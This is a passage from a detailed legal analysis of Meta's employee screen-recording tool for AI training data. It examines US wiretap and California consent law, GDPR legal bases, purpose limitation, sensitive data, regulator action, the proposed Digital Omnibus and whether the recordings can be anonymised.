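American law has no general equivalent of these conditions. The closest federal statute is the Wiretap Act, which prohibits intentionally intercepting electronic communications. Its one-party consent rule allows interception if one party to the communication has consented beforehand, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. The recruiter is a party to her exchange with the candidate, so under federal law her consent is enough to allow the recording of his words as well as hers.

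She doesn't have to give that consent explicitly. Courts can infer it from the circumstances, typically when an employer has announced that it monitors a system and the employee has kept using it. Meta never asked the recruiter for consent, but its April memos and her continued work could together amount to it. They would not count as consent under the GDPR, because continuing to do one's job is not a clear affirmative action.

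Implied consent has limits. In *Watkins v. L.M. Berry & Co.* (1983), an employer had told its sales staff that it monitored sales calls but would listen to a personal call only long enough to recognize it as personal. A supervisor then listened to a saleswoman's conversation with a friend about a job interview. A federal appeals court held that she had consented to the policy her employer had announced, not to everything it could overhear.

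Under that reasoning, the wording of Meta's notices would matter. Employees who kept working after April had arguably accepted the kinds of recording Meta had announced. If the tool also copied their clipboards and Meta had not told them, their implied consent might not cover that. *Watkins* comes from a court in another part of the country, however, and does not bind courts in California.

It is also unsettled whether the Wiretap Act covers this kind of recording. The Act defines interception as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and many courts also require the capture to happen while the message is in transit. A cursor's path has no contents in this sense. The candidate's email had already arrived when the recruiter opened it, so a snapshot of it might not count as an interception. Logging the keystrokes of her reply about the dentist might not count either, because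 the logger captures each letter before she sends the message.

Courts have disagreed about similar tools. In *United States v. Ropp*, in 2004, a federal court in California dismissed a charge against a man accused of attaching a recording device to the keyboard cable of someone else's work computer, because the keystrokes were only traveling from the keyboard to the computer. But in *O'Brien v. O'Brien*, in 2005, a Florida appeals court applied a state law modeled on the federal one and found that a wife had illegally intercepted her husband's online chats by installing software that took snapshots of them. In *Luis v. Zang*, in 2016, a federal appeals court allowed a man to sue the maker of a monitoring program that a husband had installed on a computer his wife used. The man had exchanged messages with the wife and plausibly alleged that the program copied them as they were being sent.

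MCI works more like the software in the two later cases than like a device on a cable. But both of those programs were secret, and Meta announced MCI, so even if a court decided that MCI intercepted communications, Meta could argue that its employees had impliedly consented.

California's rule is stricter. Section 632 of its Penal Code prohibits recording a confidential communication without the consent of all parties. A communication is confidential if the circumstances suggest that any party wants to keep it between them, unless they could reasonably expect someone to overhear or record it. People can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual damages, whichever is greater. An employee who has read Meta's notice would struggle to claim that she didn't expect to be recorded. But the recruiter cannot consent for the candidate, who has not read the notice.

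He would struggle to show that an email is confidential in the legal sense, because everyone who sends an email knows that the recipient gets a copy. In *People v. Nakai*, in 2010, a California appeals court held that a defendant's online chats were not confidential, partly because the other person could easily save or share them. Section 631 of the same code prohibits reading messages in transit without the consent of all parties, whether or not the messages are confidential, but he would again face the question of whether the tool captured the email in transit. A live video call would give him a stronger claim under section 632 if the tool had recorded the sound, though Meta's descriptions of MCI did not mention audio.

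### People whom Meta did not ask

The candidate is one of many people whose words could appear on a recorded screen. An advertiser might email a sales representative about next year's budget, or a husband might send his wife their child's test results. Bosworth had advised employees not to check personal email on their work computers, but the husband doesn't know which computer his wife will use.

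HR Grapevine (2026) reported that Meta said it had informed staff outside the United States when the tool might capture their messages to American colleagues. These staff had no practical way to refuse other than to stop writing to those colleagues. There is no sign that Meta notified people outside the company.

An employee's consent does not cover other people whose messages appear on the employee's screen, because the GDPR requires consent from the person the data is about. A recruiter, for example, could not consent for a candidate who emails her. She could add a warning to her emails, but he would see it only when she replied, after the tool had captured his first message. With the June pause, his privacy still depended on her, since she would have to guess that his email was private before reading it.

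Moving the recording out of California might not avoid that state's law either. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied the all-party rule to a brokerage whose staff in Atlanta had recorded calls with clients in California. A Californian who writes to a Meta employee in Texas could cite that decision, although it concerned telephone calls. Meta could avoid much of this legal risk by not recording email and chat apps, but its agents would then learn less about two of the most common office tasks.

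### Whether the employer should decide

There is a reasonable case that the recording should not depend on individual consent. Meta owns the laptops, pays for the hours and gave notice. It typically owns the code its engineers write, and colleagues reuse that code without asking the engineer's permission. The clicks that produced the code seem less personal than the code itself. Employees can also use their phones for private matters, and those who still object can look for another job, which is easier for a Meta engineer than for most people. And a company could not run its security software if every employee could refuse to be logged.

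This argument is fairly persuasive for records of how people use menus in company software, but weaker for the content of their screens. Owning a laptop does not entitle a company to know about the candidate's operation, and employees cannot keep such a detail private by using their own phones if it appears in a work message.

The option to quit is also weak evidence that employees freely agree to be recorded. Existing employees had accepted their jobs before MCI existed, and Meta introduced it while preparing to lay off thousands of people. An engineer on an H-1B visa, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after a job ends to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. In Europe, the EDPB rejects a similar argument about customers. According to a summary of its guidelines on JD Supra, a company that refuses to serve people unless they consent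 cannot prove they had a free choice by saying they could have gone to a competitor.

Ownership, pay and notice might entitle Meta to record people without their consent, but they do not show that anyone consented. An employer that relies on them should have to explain why it needs the recordings. That need is easier to justify for security logs than for training data, because security software that covers only volunteers would leave the company exposed, whereas other developers have obtained recordings of computer use from people who agreed to provide them.

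### What a real opt-in would need

A voluntary program would have to start with the recorder off. Employees would also have to be able to refuse without any penalty, formal or informal, which is harder to ensure. A promise from senior management would not be enough if an employee's manager could see who had declined, or had a target for how many of the team took part. Meta could have someone outside the reporting line recruit volunteers and keep their names from managers. Keeping the names secret would be difficult in a small team, where colleagues may notice who has the software.

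Payment would at least partly address the engineer's complaint about exploitation. The EDPB does not rule out incentives, but the organization must prove that people still agreed freely. The amount matters because most people could easily turn down a bonus worth 1% of their salary, while a 20% bonus would soon feel like a pay cut to everyone who refused.

A separate device would best protect other people's privacy. Volunteers could work for a few hours a week on a second laptop, or in an isolated virtual computer, with no personal accounts and with invented correspondents. They could review each session and delete parts before handing it over. The drawback is that the work would be staged, which would matter little for teaching AI to use dropdown menus but more for teaching it to code. For coding, Meta could give volunteers a copy of a real codebase without the related messages.

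Meta might need only a few volunteers if, as Bosworth said, variety matters more than volume. But people who handle confidential material, such as lawyers and recruiters, might be the least willing to take part. Meta would then have a reason to pressure the few it could find, and it would be hard to hide who had refused in such a small group.

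## European colleagues' messages and the GDPR

Meta's question-and-answer document about MCI covers whether the tool will capture the conversations of employees outside the US. Paul and Sterling quote the answer: if a US colleague has the tool on while chatting or emailing with someone abroad, "that activity would be captured." Meta therefore knew that it would collect messages from Europe, and whether it was allowed to do so depends on the GDPR.

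### From Dublin to a training set

Suppose that in May the recruiter from the earlier example gets a chat message from a colleague in Dublin who helps her interview candidates. The colleague asks her to take the five o'clock interview because she has a scan at the hospital. The colleague's laptop has no recorder, but MCI may take a snapshot of her message on the recruiter's screen. The recruiter types "hope the scan goes well", which the tool logs letter by letter, and opens her calendar to move the interview.

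The recording then goes to Meta's data warehouse. A researcher could make a training example by pairing what was on the screen with what the recruiter did next, so that a model learns to open the calendar after a message like this one. The message is useful because it gives the reason for the click. A model learning only where to find the calendar button would not need it. This difference matters for several of the legal questions because Meta described the tool as a way to learn how people use computers, not as a way to learn from what they write to each other.

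### Whether the GDPR reaches a laptop in California

Under Article 3, the GDPR applies to processing "in the context of the activities of an establishment" in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. It also applies to organizations without an EU establishment if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behavior there.

Meta has a large establishment in Dublin, so the argument would be about the words "in the context of". The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has read them broadly. In *Google Spain* (2014), Google argued that its American parent company ran the search engine and that its Spanish office only promoted advertising. The court held that EU law applied anyway, because the advertising made the search engine profitable and the two activities were inextricably linked. The colleague could similarly argue that her message exists only because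 the Dublin office works with California every day. Meta could reply that the Dublin office would do the same work if MCI did not exist, so the office's work and MCI are not linked as advertising and search are.

A simpler argument, which does not depend on how broadly those words are read, is that the Irish company that employs the colleague has to handle her work messages lawfully. If it lets them go to an American company that it knows will record them for AI training, it is disclosing personal data from inside the EU.

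The monitoring rule seems less useful to the European colleague. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the Vienna privacy group noyb, told Reuters that one issue could be whether the capture of European data is "incidental" or counts as monitoring. The EDPB considers why an organization collects data about Europeans, and especially whether it goes on to analyze their behavior, so not every collection counts as monitoring. Meta uses MCI to study the recruiter's behavior, and the colleague's message is only something the recruiter reacts to. The rule might matter more for a job candidate in Munich who emails the recruiter directly and has no dealings with Meta's Irish company.

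Meta seems to regard the European data as a by-product. It told the regulator that the tool's "primary purpose" did not cover EU employees' data or recordings of what was on the screen, according to a DPC spokesperson quoted by Reuters. The GDPR has no general exception for incidental processing, although The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) suggests that it has exceptions in some contexts. Collecting or storing personal data counts as processing whether or not the organization wanted the data. Treating the data as a by-product could help Meta argue that it was not monitoring Europeans, but this would not be enough if the Irish company is responsible for disclosing their messages.

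### Which Meta company is responsible

The GDPR places most duties on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. For MCI, the controller is probably the American parent company, since its executives launched the program. The Irish company is the controller for the ordinary handling of its employees' messages.

Two organizations can also be joint controllers for a stage of processing that both influence. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a German clothing retailer shared responsibility with Facebook for collecting its website visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, because the retailer had put Facebook's "Like" button on the site. The retailer was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. By analogy, the Irish company might be responsible for letting messages reach MCI, and the American company for training on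 them. The analogy is imperfect because the retailer chose to install the button, whereas it is unknown whether anyone at the Irish company had a say in MCI.

The answer could also affect which regulator is in charge. A company with a main establishment in the EU deals mostly with the regulator of the country where that establishment is, which is why the DPC usually leads on Meta. But in a 2024 opinion, the EDPB wrote that an EU office counts as the main establishment only if it makes the decisions about the processing and has the power to implement them. If Meta made every decision about MCI in California, regulators in Hamburg or Paris might be able to act without waiting for the DPC. Meta might keep MCI outside the GDPR by arguing that its Irish company had nothing to do with the program, but if that argument failed, Meta could face several regulators instead of one.

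### Legitimate interests in three steps

If the GDPR applies, Meta needed a legal basis both to record the message and to train on it. Meta has not publicly named one, and its spokesperson Arnold declined to answer Reuters' detailed questions about the program's legality. Meta cannot rely on consent, because nobody asked the colleague for it. Her employment contract would not provide a legal basis either, because a company can employ someone in Dublin to interview candidates without training AI on her messages.

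That leaves legitimate interests, which AI developers commonly rely on. The data policy think tank CIPL (2025) argues that it is often the most appropriate basis for AI training. The main guidance is the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024. According to Matheson's *EDPB publishes eagerly anticipated opinion on AI models*, the DPC had asked the board when an AI model counts as anonymous, whether legitimate interests is an appropriate basis for developing and deploying one, and how unlawful processing during development affects the model's later use. The board answered that a company can rely on legitimate interests if it passes a three-step test, and that national regulators have to judge each case on its facts.

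The company must first identify an interest that is lawful, precisely described and real rather than speculative. Meta would probably pass this step. The board's examples include developing a conversational agent to assist users, and an agent that operates office software is fairly similar. The Court of Justice confirmed in October 2024 that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate. Meta would do better to describe a specific interest, such as teaching a model to schedule meetings, than to cite "training AI models", because the next step depends on what the data is for.

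The second step, necessity, requires that the processing serve the interest and that no less intrusive method would achieve the same result. Meta's best argument is that office agents have to deal with email and chat, and that without the messages a model would not learn from a recording why people click where they do. The messages also have to be realistic, because people write to real colleagues in ways that hired actors might not think of.

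This argument is reasonable but hard to reconcile with what Meta told the DPC. If screen content and EU employee data are outside the tool's primary purpose, Meta could presumably achieve that purpose without the colleague's message. If the message is valuable for training, the statement to the DPC was at best incomplete. Meta might say that it wanted messages in general but had no particular need for European ones, but then it should have left those out. It could probably have used its employee directory to pause the recorder whenever a chat included someone in the EU. This filter would have missed some messages, such as those quoted in long email threads, but it would have made the recording much less intrusive.

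Meta would also have to explain why recording volunteers as they messaged invented correspondents would not have been enough. Zuckerberg's argument about learning from very smart people does little to justify keeping a colleague's message about a hospital appointment.

In the last step, the company weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses. Meta has a decent case here too. The colleague wrote about work, on a system her employer provides, to someone who would read it. Meta promised not to use the data to assess anyone's performance, and said it had told employees outside the US about the tool. No single message matters much to a model that learns from millions of examples, and the summaries Meta announced in June might leave out private details.

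The other side is largely about what the colleague could reasonably expect. In its opinion, the EDPB advises regulators to consider the context in which people gave their data and their relationship with the company, and cautions that mentioning a use in a privacy notice does not necessarily mean people can reasonably expect it. The colleague would expect the recruiter to read her message, and perhaps security software to scan it. She would be less likely to expect Meta to train AI on it, at least before Meta's notice. After the notice she might, but she still could not do her job without writing to California.

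She also had no control over the recording. The opinion lists measures that can tip the balance in a company's favor, such as replacing personal data with invented data, waiting between collecting data and using it, and letting people opt out without giving a reason. Meta's June concessions gave the recruiter the pause button, but no report describes any way for the colleague to object. An objection would have been difficult to honor, since Meta had told staff that it could not look up or delete an individual's data. The exposure in June weakens Meta's case because it shows that the risk to her privacy was real.

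In May 2025, a German appeals court in Cologne accepted Meta's argument that it had a legitimate interest in training AI on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users, and refused to stop the training. Those users had published the posts themselves, and Meta had given them notice and a form to object. The colleague did not publish the message and has no form to object, though Meta has perhaps given notice.

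Meta would probably fail the test for the text of European colleagues' messages, most clearly at the necessity step. It has a much better case for mechanical data about the recruiter, such as her cursor's path while the message is open, because this reveals almost nothing about the colleague.

### Whether training is compatible with the original purpose

Sardeli's main objection is about purpose limitation. She told Reuters that employees' messages were originally collected for work communication and to fulfill an employment contract, and that feeding them into an AI model is "incompatible with that initial purpose". If she is right, a legitimate interest would not be enough to make the program lawful, because Article 6(4) lets a company use data for an incompatible purpose only if the person consents or a specific law permits it.

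Reuse can still be compatible with the original purpose. Article 6(4) lists five things to consider: how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which the company collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the reuse could affect the person, and whether there are safeguards such as encryption.

The link between the two purposes seems weak, though Meta could say that both concern office work and that the resulting agent might one day help the colleague reschedule her interviews. She wrote to get somebody to cover for her, which didn't require training an AI. The context also favors her, because she depends on her employer and can't easily take such conversations elsewhere. The message also mentions her health, which counts against Meta.

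The possible consequences for her are harder to assess. One message is very unlikely to harm her by itself. But Bosworth planned for agents to do most of the work, and she might reasonably mind contributing to an agent that could replace her. Any individual contribution would make almost no difference to whether Meta builds one, so this is a stronger objection to the whole program than to the use of her message. The access controls Meta described as a safeguard later failed, and one employee's analysis suggested that the tool stored data unencrypted, though Meta disputed the employee's conclusions.

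Meta could also argue that MCI did not reuse the message, because the tool collected it separately, for training, when it appeared on the recruiter's screen. Compatibility would then be irrelevant. This argument seems rather artificial, since Meta already had the message on its chat system and copied it from there to a screen and then to a dataset. Meta would also still need a legal basis, so it would still have to pass the necessity and balancing steps.

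The law firm Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) says only that training on workplace messages "may" be a new purpose that needs its own justification. No regulator or court has ruled on MCI, but Sardeli's conclusion seems likely to be right for private remarks in messages, and perhaps less so for routine ones such as "moved to Friday".

### The hospital appointment

Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing certain sensitive data, including data about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and trade union membership. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but not a company's legitimate interests.

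The threshold for health data is low. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that a church volunteer had processed health data when she wrote on a web page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The hospital scan would very likely count too. The GDPR gives trade union membership the same special protection, which would very likely cover a message in which someone in Dublin tells an American colleague that she has joined a union. Such a message is realistic in a year when Meta's employees were organizing against the recording.

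In a 2023 judgment against Meta, the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's prohibition on processing sensitive data applies even if a company is not trying to obtain such data, so it may not help Meta to say that it did not want this data. The court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set as soon as it contains one sensitive item. A recorder that takes pictures of inboxes fairly clearly collects data this way. Meta would say that it had safeguards for "sensitive content", but its best defense would be a filter that removes such content before the tool saves anything, and it has not described one.

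### Notice, impact assessment and transfer

The GDPR also requires an organization to tell people why it is processing their data, its legal basis for doing so, how long it will keep the data, and that they have the right to object. Arnold said that Meta had notified non-US employees about the tool "in the interest of transparency", which sounds more like a courtesy than the notice the GDPR requires. Meta's notice may have included all of this information, but the notice is not public.

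A company that gets a person's data from someone else must inform that person within a month, as Ecovis explains in its account of a Lithuanian insurance case. Strictly, this would apply to customers and job candidates in Europe whose emails appeared on a recorded screen. A company is exempt if informing people would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, for instance by publishing the information. There is no sign that Meta did this.

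Meta probably also needed a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of risks that a company must complete before starting any processing likely to be high-risk. The DPC's published list of activities that require one includes using personal data on a large scale for a purpose other than the original one, and systematically monitoring people's behavior. MCI fits the first of these if the GDPR applies to the messages, even if Meta was not monitoring Europeans.

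Arnold told Reuters that Meta had "carefully considered and mitigated potential privacy risks". The privacy review that Bosworth mentioned may have been an impact assessment under the GDPR or an internal procedure that covered only the US. A regulator can open an inquiry over a missing assessment alone. In 2024 the DPC investigated whether Google had carried out an assessment before training an AI model, and called such assessments "of crucial importance", as Fortune (2024) reported. If Meta did complete an assessment that covered Europeans, Bosworth's concession that the tool fell short of its privacy review would be damaging, because it would mean Meta had identified the risks and then not followed its own conclusions.

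Finally, the message left the EU, and the Irish company needs a legal mechanism to transfer personal data to the American one. In 2023 the DPC fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Facebook users' data to the US. The EU has since approved the Data Privacy Framework, which lets American companies receive European data if they certify that they follow its principles. The certification covers employee data only if the company specifically says so.

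If Meta's certification covers this data, the company can probably transfer ordinary work messages without difficulty. But one of the framework's principles prohibits companies from processing data in ways incompatible with the purpose they collected it for, so even a valid transfer mechanism would not settle Sardeli's objection.

### What the Irish regulator has done

Johnny Ryan, who directs the enforcement unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, told Reuters in May that it was "essential" for the DPC to investigate MCI. He argued that the case concerned not only Meta's employees but also those in every sector where AI could replace them.

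There is no public sign that the Data Protection Commission (DPC) has opened an inquiry. The Next Web reported on 1 June that it had not yet done so, and the latest announcements on its website at the beginning of October did not mention MCI. The DPC could have opened an inquiry without announcing it, but it has publicized similar ones. For example, it announced its inquiry into X's use of public posts to train its Grok models when that inquiry began (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

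Meta's explanation of the tool's purpose to the regulator, as Reuters described it, looks more like what the Data Protection Commission (DPC) calls supervision. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report published in September, the DPC describes supervision as a voluntary process, distinct from formal inquiries, in which it tries to influence products before companies start processing data. The report covers 2021 to 2025, so MCI falls outside its period. During those years, the DPC engaged with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, reported that the DPC expects more cases involving AI agents.

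Supervision has changed Meta's plans before. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it wanted to train its language model on Europeans' public posts. It paused the plan that June after the DPC raised concerns. The Law Society Gazette's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) reports that Meta later returned with clearer notices and easier objection forms, and that the DPC asked it for a report on how well its safeguards worked. Such supervision works best when a company consults the regulator before launching something in Europe. Meta launched MCI in America, and it is not known whether it told the DPC before it started recording.

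The Data Protection Commission (DPC) came much closer to the issue in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026. It disclosed that several technology companies had planned to train models on data that AI agents extract from their users' private messages, and that it had secured commitments that this would not happen. The DPC called training on private communications "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and wrote that the practice "is not compliant with the GDPR". It was also concerned about people who write to someone who has such an agent without knowing that the agent can read their messages.

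The statement concerns consumers who connect an agent to their email or messaging accounts, and does not mention MCI, employees or Meta. Nor is it a formal decision that Meta could appeal or would have to obey. But its reasoning about the people on the other end of a conversation applies to MCI almost unchanged. Meta could argue that a chat about interview schedules is not a private communication when it takes place on a company system. That argument would be weaker for the message about the hospital appointment, and weaker still for an email from a husband in France to his wife's personal Gmail account while she is working in California. If the DPC opened an inquiry, Meta would have to explain why recording a colleague's laptop is less intrusive than letting an agent read a friend's inbox.

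An employee could also file a complaint. The Irish High Court recently ruled against Meta and confirmed that the DPC can expand an inquiry beyond the complaint that started it. According to Ecovis, the case began with one Facebook user who in 2018 wanted the raw data that the company held about him in Hive, the warehouse system that also held the MCI tables. The DPC's draft decision proposed fines of €360 million to €430 million. A complaint about one message from Dublin could therefore lead the DPC to examine the whole program, at least as far as it involves Europeans.

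### How the Digital Omnibus would change the answer

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. A new Article 88c would clarify when companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* notes that companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests. An explanatory document published by the Council of the EU lists an unconditional right to object among the safeguards.

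The Council, which represents the member states' governments, changed its position on the article during 2026. In April the governments explicitly opposed it, Agence Europe (2026) reported, although the EDPB and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor had supported it provided it came with safeguards. A compromise text in May deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). By October it had returned as Article 88bis, and on 21 October the Council adopted it as part of its negotiating position.

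Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against that position, according to Rudl (2026) in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Germany had pressed harder than any other country for looser rules, so its vote was not a protest against AI training. The objections to the AI article came from other countries. Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to naming one technology in a law that is supposed to be technology-neutral, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.

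Commentators disagree about how much the article would allow. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it a "digital expropriation" under which companies would automatically have an overriding interest in using personal data for AI, including chats from decades ago. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reads it more narrowly, arguing that the balancing test would remain because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to. The think tank CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026) welcomed the Commission's version because it would remove legal uncertainty that has held back AI development in Europe.

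Cornelißen's reading fits the reference to the existing legal basis better. If it is right, Meta could more easily show that training AI is a legitimate interest, though that was never its main problem, and it would still have to explain why it needed the colleague's message. Under noyb's reading, Meta might have to provide almost no justification.

The colleague would gain little from the Council's safeguards. The Commission had proposed an unconditional right to object, but the Council's text instead refers to Article 21 of the GDPR, which, as noyb points out, would apply anyway. That article requires her to give reasons relating to her own situation, and Meta can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

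The amendments could help Meta most with the hospital appointment. According to Cornelißen, the Council would tolerate sensitive data that enters training material incidentally, as long as the company did not set out to collect it. A company that finds such data would have to delete it or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Meta could plausibly say that it never set out to collect medical information, but a regulator might answer that recording inboxes predictably captures health details. It is unclear how predictable a result can be and still count as incidental.

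Purpose limitation is a separate requirement, so naming a legal basis for AI training would not by itself make training compatible with the reason the colleague wrote her message. Sardeli's objection could still hold after the reform, though Meta would surely argue that lawmakers who permitted AI training must have meant to permit reusing data for it.

The Commission's proposal would also require companies to report a data breach to the regulator only if it is likely to pose a high risk to people, so Meta could more easily have avoided reporting an exposure like the one in June. Companies could also more easily refuse people's requests to see their own data. A study by the European Trade Union Institute concluded that the proposal would weaken employees' data protection rights, according to a November summary on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page.

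None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and cannot negotiate with the Council until it has done so. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat, said she accepts no compromises on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda", Ströbele Romero reported. They were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

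Even if the Council's text became law unchanged, it would probably not legalize the recordings Meta made in spring 2026, because regulators generally judge conduct by the rules in force at the time. But as far as outsiders know, Meta still has the recordings. If it trained a model on them after the reform, it could argue that the new rules cover the training, and a regulator would have to decide whether a company may lawfully train on messages it had no right to collect.

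## Whether the recordings could be made anonymous or deleted

According to Paul and Sterling, Meta's question-and-answer document said that MCI data would be "dissociated" from information identifying employees, so nobody could look up or delete an individual's data.

Neither the GDPR nor California's privacy law uses the word "dissociated", which could mean either anonymous or pseudonymised. Data is anonymous if nobody can realistically trace it to a person. Privacy law then stops applying, and Meta could keep the recordings indefinitely and train on them as often as it liked. Data is pseudonymised if Meta has removed the names but someone could still link the records to people. It is then still personal data, and where the GDPR applies, the recruiter's colleague in Dublin could ask for a copy or for its deletion.

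Meta may have meant only that its tables have no column naming the employee. That would slow a search, but such a table can still contain many names. According to the documents WIRED saw, the exposed tables still held private conversations, so the dissociation evidently did not remove everything personal.

### What counts as anonymous in Europe

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, reproduced in *GDPR Recitals*, data is anonymous if neither the company nor anyone else could identify the person by "means reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how regulators would apply this test. The draft was open for public comment until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

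In the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others so that they can be treated differently. This does not require a name. If only one person on a street is wearing a black suit and walking a dog, that description identifies them. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, for example because identifying anyone would take disproportionate effort or because the law effectively prevents it.

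The draft would make it hard for Meta to rely on its own rules. A contractual ban on identifying people does not count as a legal prohibition, so a promise by researchers not to identify anyone would help only alongside technical barriers. The EDPB also cautions against arguing that nobody has a motive to identify people, and it lists colleagues and rogue employees among those who might. If a company handles anonymous and personal records together, the whole dataset counts as containing personal data. Meta would therefore have to protect everyone in a table from identification before it could call the table anonymous.

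Companies should also avoid describing data as "de-identified" if people are still identifiable, the EDPB writes. The same presumably goes for "dissociated".

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

Whether data is personal can depend on who holds it. The leading case is *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice about the aftermath of a bank failure.

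When Spain's Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency, had to decide whether the bank's shareholders and creditors deserved compensation. It invited them to comment, and 2,855 people sent in 23,822 comments. The SRB gave each comment a random 33-digit code and passed 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the SRB could link a code to an author. Some authors complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

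The court held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB because it had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte, provided that it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters by other means, such as comparing the comments with other data. The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty arises when an organization collects the data and depends on whether that organization can identify the people concerned at that point. The case was about a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

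Meta's position resembles the SRB's much more than Deloitte's. A Meta researcher who sees only coded recordings still works for the company that runs the chat system, the calendars and the staff directory. Destroying the key would not make the recordings anonymous while the original messages remain in Meta's mail and chat systems, because anyone with access to both the recordings and those systems could match the text and find the sender.

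The ruling might help an outside contractor that received the recordings and could not recognize anyone in them. It would not excuse Meta from informing people, because Meta knew whose laptop it was recording when it collected the data. Meta also could not easily claim that a typed opinion is not about the person who typed it. The CJEU's press release on the judgment, *EDPS v SRB (Concept of personal data)* (2025), states that personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to their authors.

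The European Commission added to the uncertainty by giving its own interpretation of the judgment in the Digital Omnibus, according to Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) in *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*. The Commission's proposal would have narrowed the GDPR's definition of personal data. In October, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states want to keep the existing definition. The narrower definition would probably not have helped Meta much, because it focused on whether the company holding the data can identify people, and Meta can.

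### Requests that Meta says it cannot answer

Meta's best argument for refusing individual requests is Article 11 of the GDPR, which activeMind.legal reproduces. A company that does not need to know who people are doesn't have to collect extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can also demonstrate that it cannot identify the person making a request, most of that person's rights, including access and deletion, do not apply unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

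The colleague in Dublin could easily give Meta the date, the recruiter's name and the wording of her message about the hospital scan, and Meta could search for that text. Finding a snapshot of the message would be harder, because Meta would first have to run text recognition on its images. According to activeMind.legal's *Recital 57*, a company should not refuse information that people offer in order to exercise their rights. IAPP's *Article 11 GDPR processing data that does not require identification* criticizes companies for misreading Article 11 as grounds to reject requests. Article 11 also does not affect the right to object.

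Searching the recordings for one sentence doesn't require an index linking every recording to an employee. Meta could fairly object to building such an index, because it would create the risk that removing the names was supposed to reduce. Meta could delete recordings by date, or all of them, without knowing whose they were.

### California's definition

California's privacy law exempts "deidentified" information, which nobody can reasonably link to a particular person or use to infer anything about them. Since 2023, a business claiming the exemption has also had to take reasonable measures to keep the information from being associated with a person or household, publicly commit not to reidentify it, and bind anyone who receives it to the same restrictions by contract (Washington Legal Foundation, 2022).

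These conditions closely follow a test that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published in 2012. JD Supra quotes the FTC as requiring "a reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody can link the data to a particular consumer, computer or other device. It would be hard to show that MCI recordings meet this test, since each came from one employee's laptop.

No report mentions a public commitment by Meta about MCI data, and a document for staff would not be one. Without a public commitment, Meta cannot use the exemption, however thoroughly it removed the names, but it could fix this by adding a paragraph to a privacy policy. California's previous definition of deidentified information also required businesses to have processes to prevent its accidental release. The exposure would have counted directly against Meta under that rule, but now it is only evidence about whether Meta's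 measures were reasonable. If the exemption does not apply, employees in California keep their rights over the data, including the right to ask for deletion.

### Identifying the recruiter from five log entries

Suppose Meta replaces the recruiter's name with a code, E-4471, and removes her email address. These invented entries remain from one Tuesday:

| Time | Entry for E-4471 |
|---|---|
| 9:02 a.m. | Laptop wakes |
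| 10:02 a.m. | Opens the address of a table of candidates for data center jobs |
| 10:03 a.m. | Types "dentist, back by 3" |
| 1:24 p.m. | Laptop goes to sleep |
| 2:51 p.m. | Laptop wakes |

Suppose also that the dataset covers 50,000 employees and a colleague wants to know who E-4471 is. Only 40 recruiters use that candidate table. The colleague checks their calendars and finds three who were unavailable early that afternoon. Two of them were in video meetings, so their laptops were awake, which leaves one person. The person who received the message about the dentist would not need these steps.

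The colleague can now read everything else filed under E-4471, which may be two months of work. It includes the candidate's operation and the Dublin colleague's hospital scan.

One employee said she found the web address and the sleep times, among other data, in the MCI logs, but Meta disputed her conclusions. Without the address and sleep times, the search would take longer, but the typed message and the calendars might be enough. The EDPB gives a similar example of an app developer removing names from its users' location records. A record that shows someone in one residential building every night and one office every weekday still reveals where they live and work.

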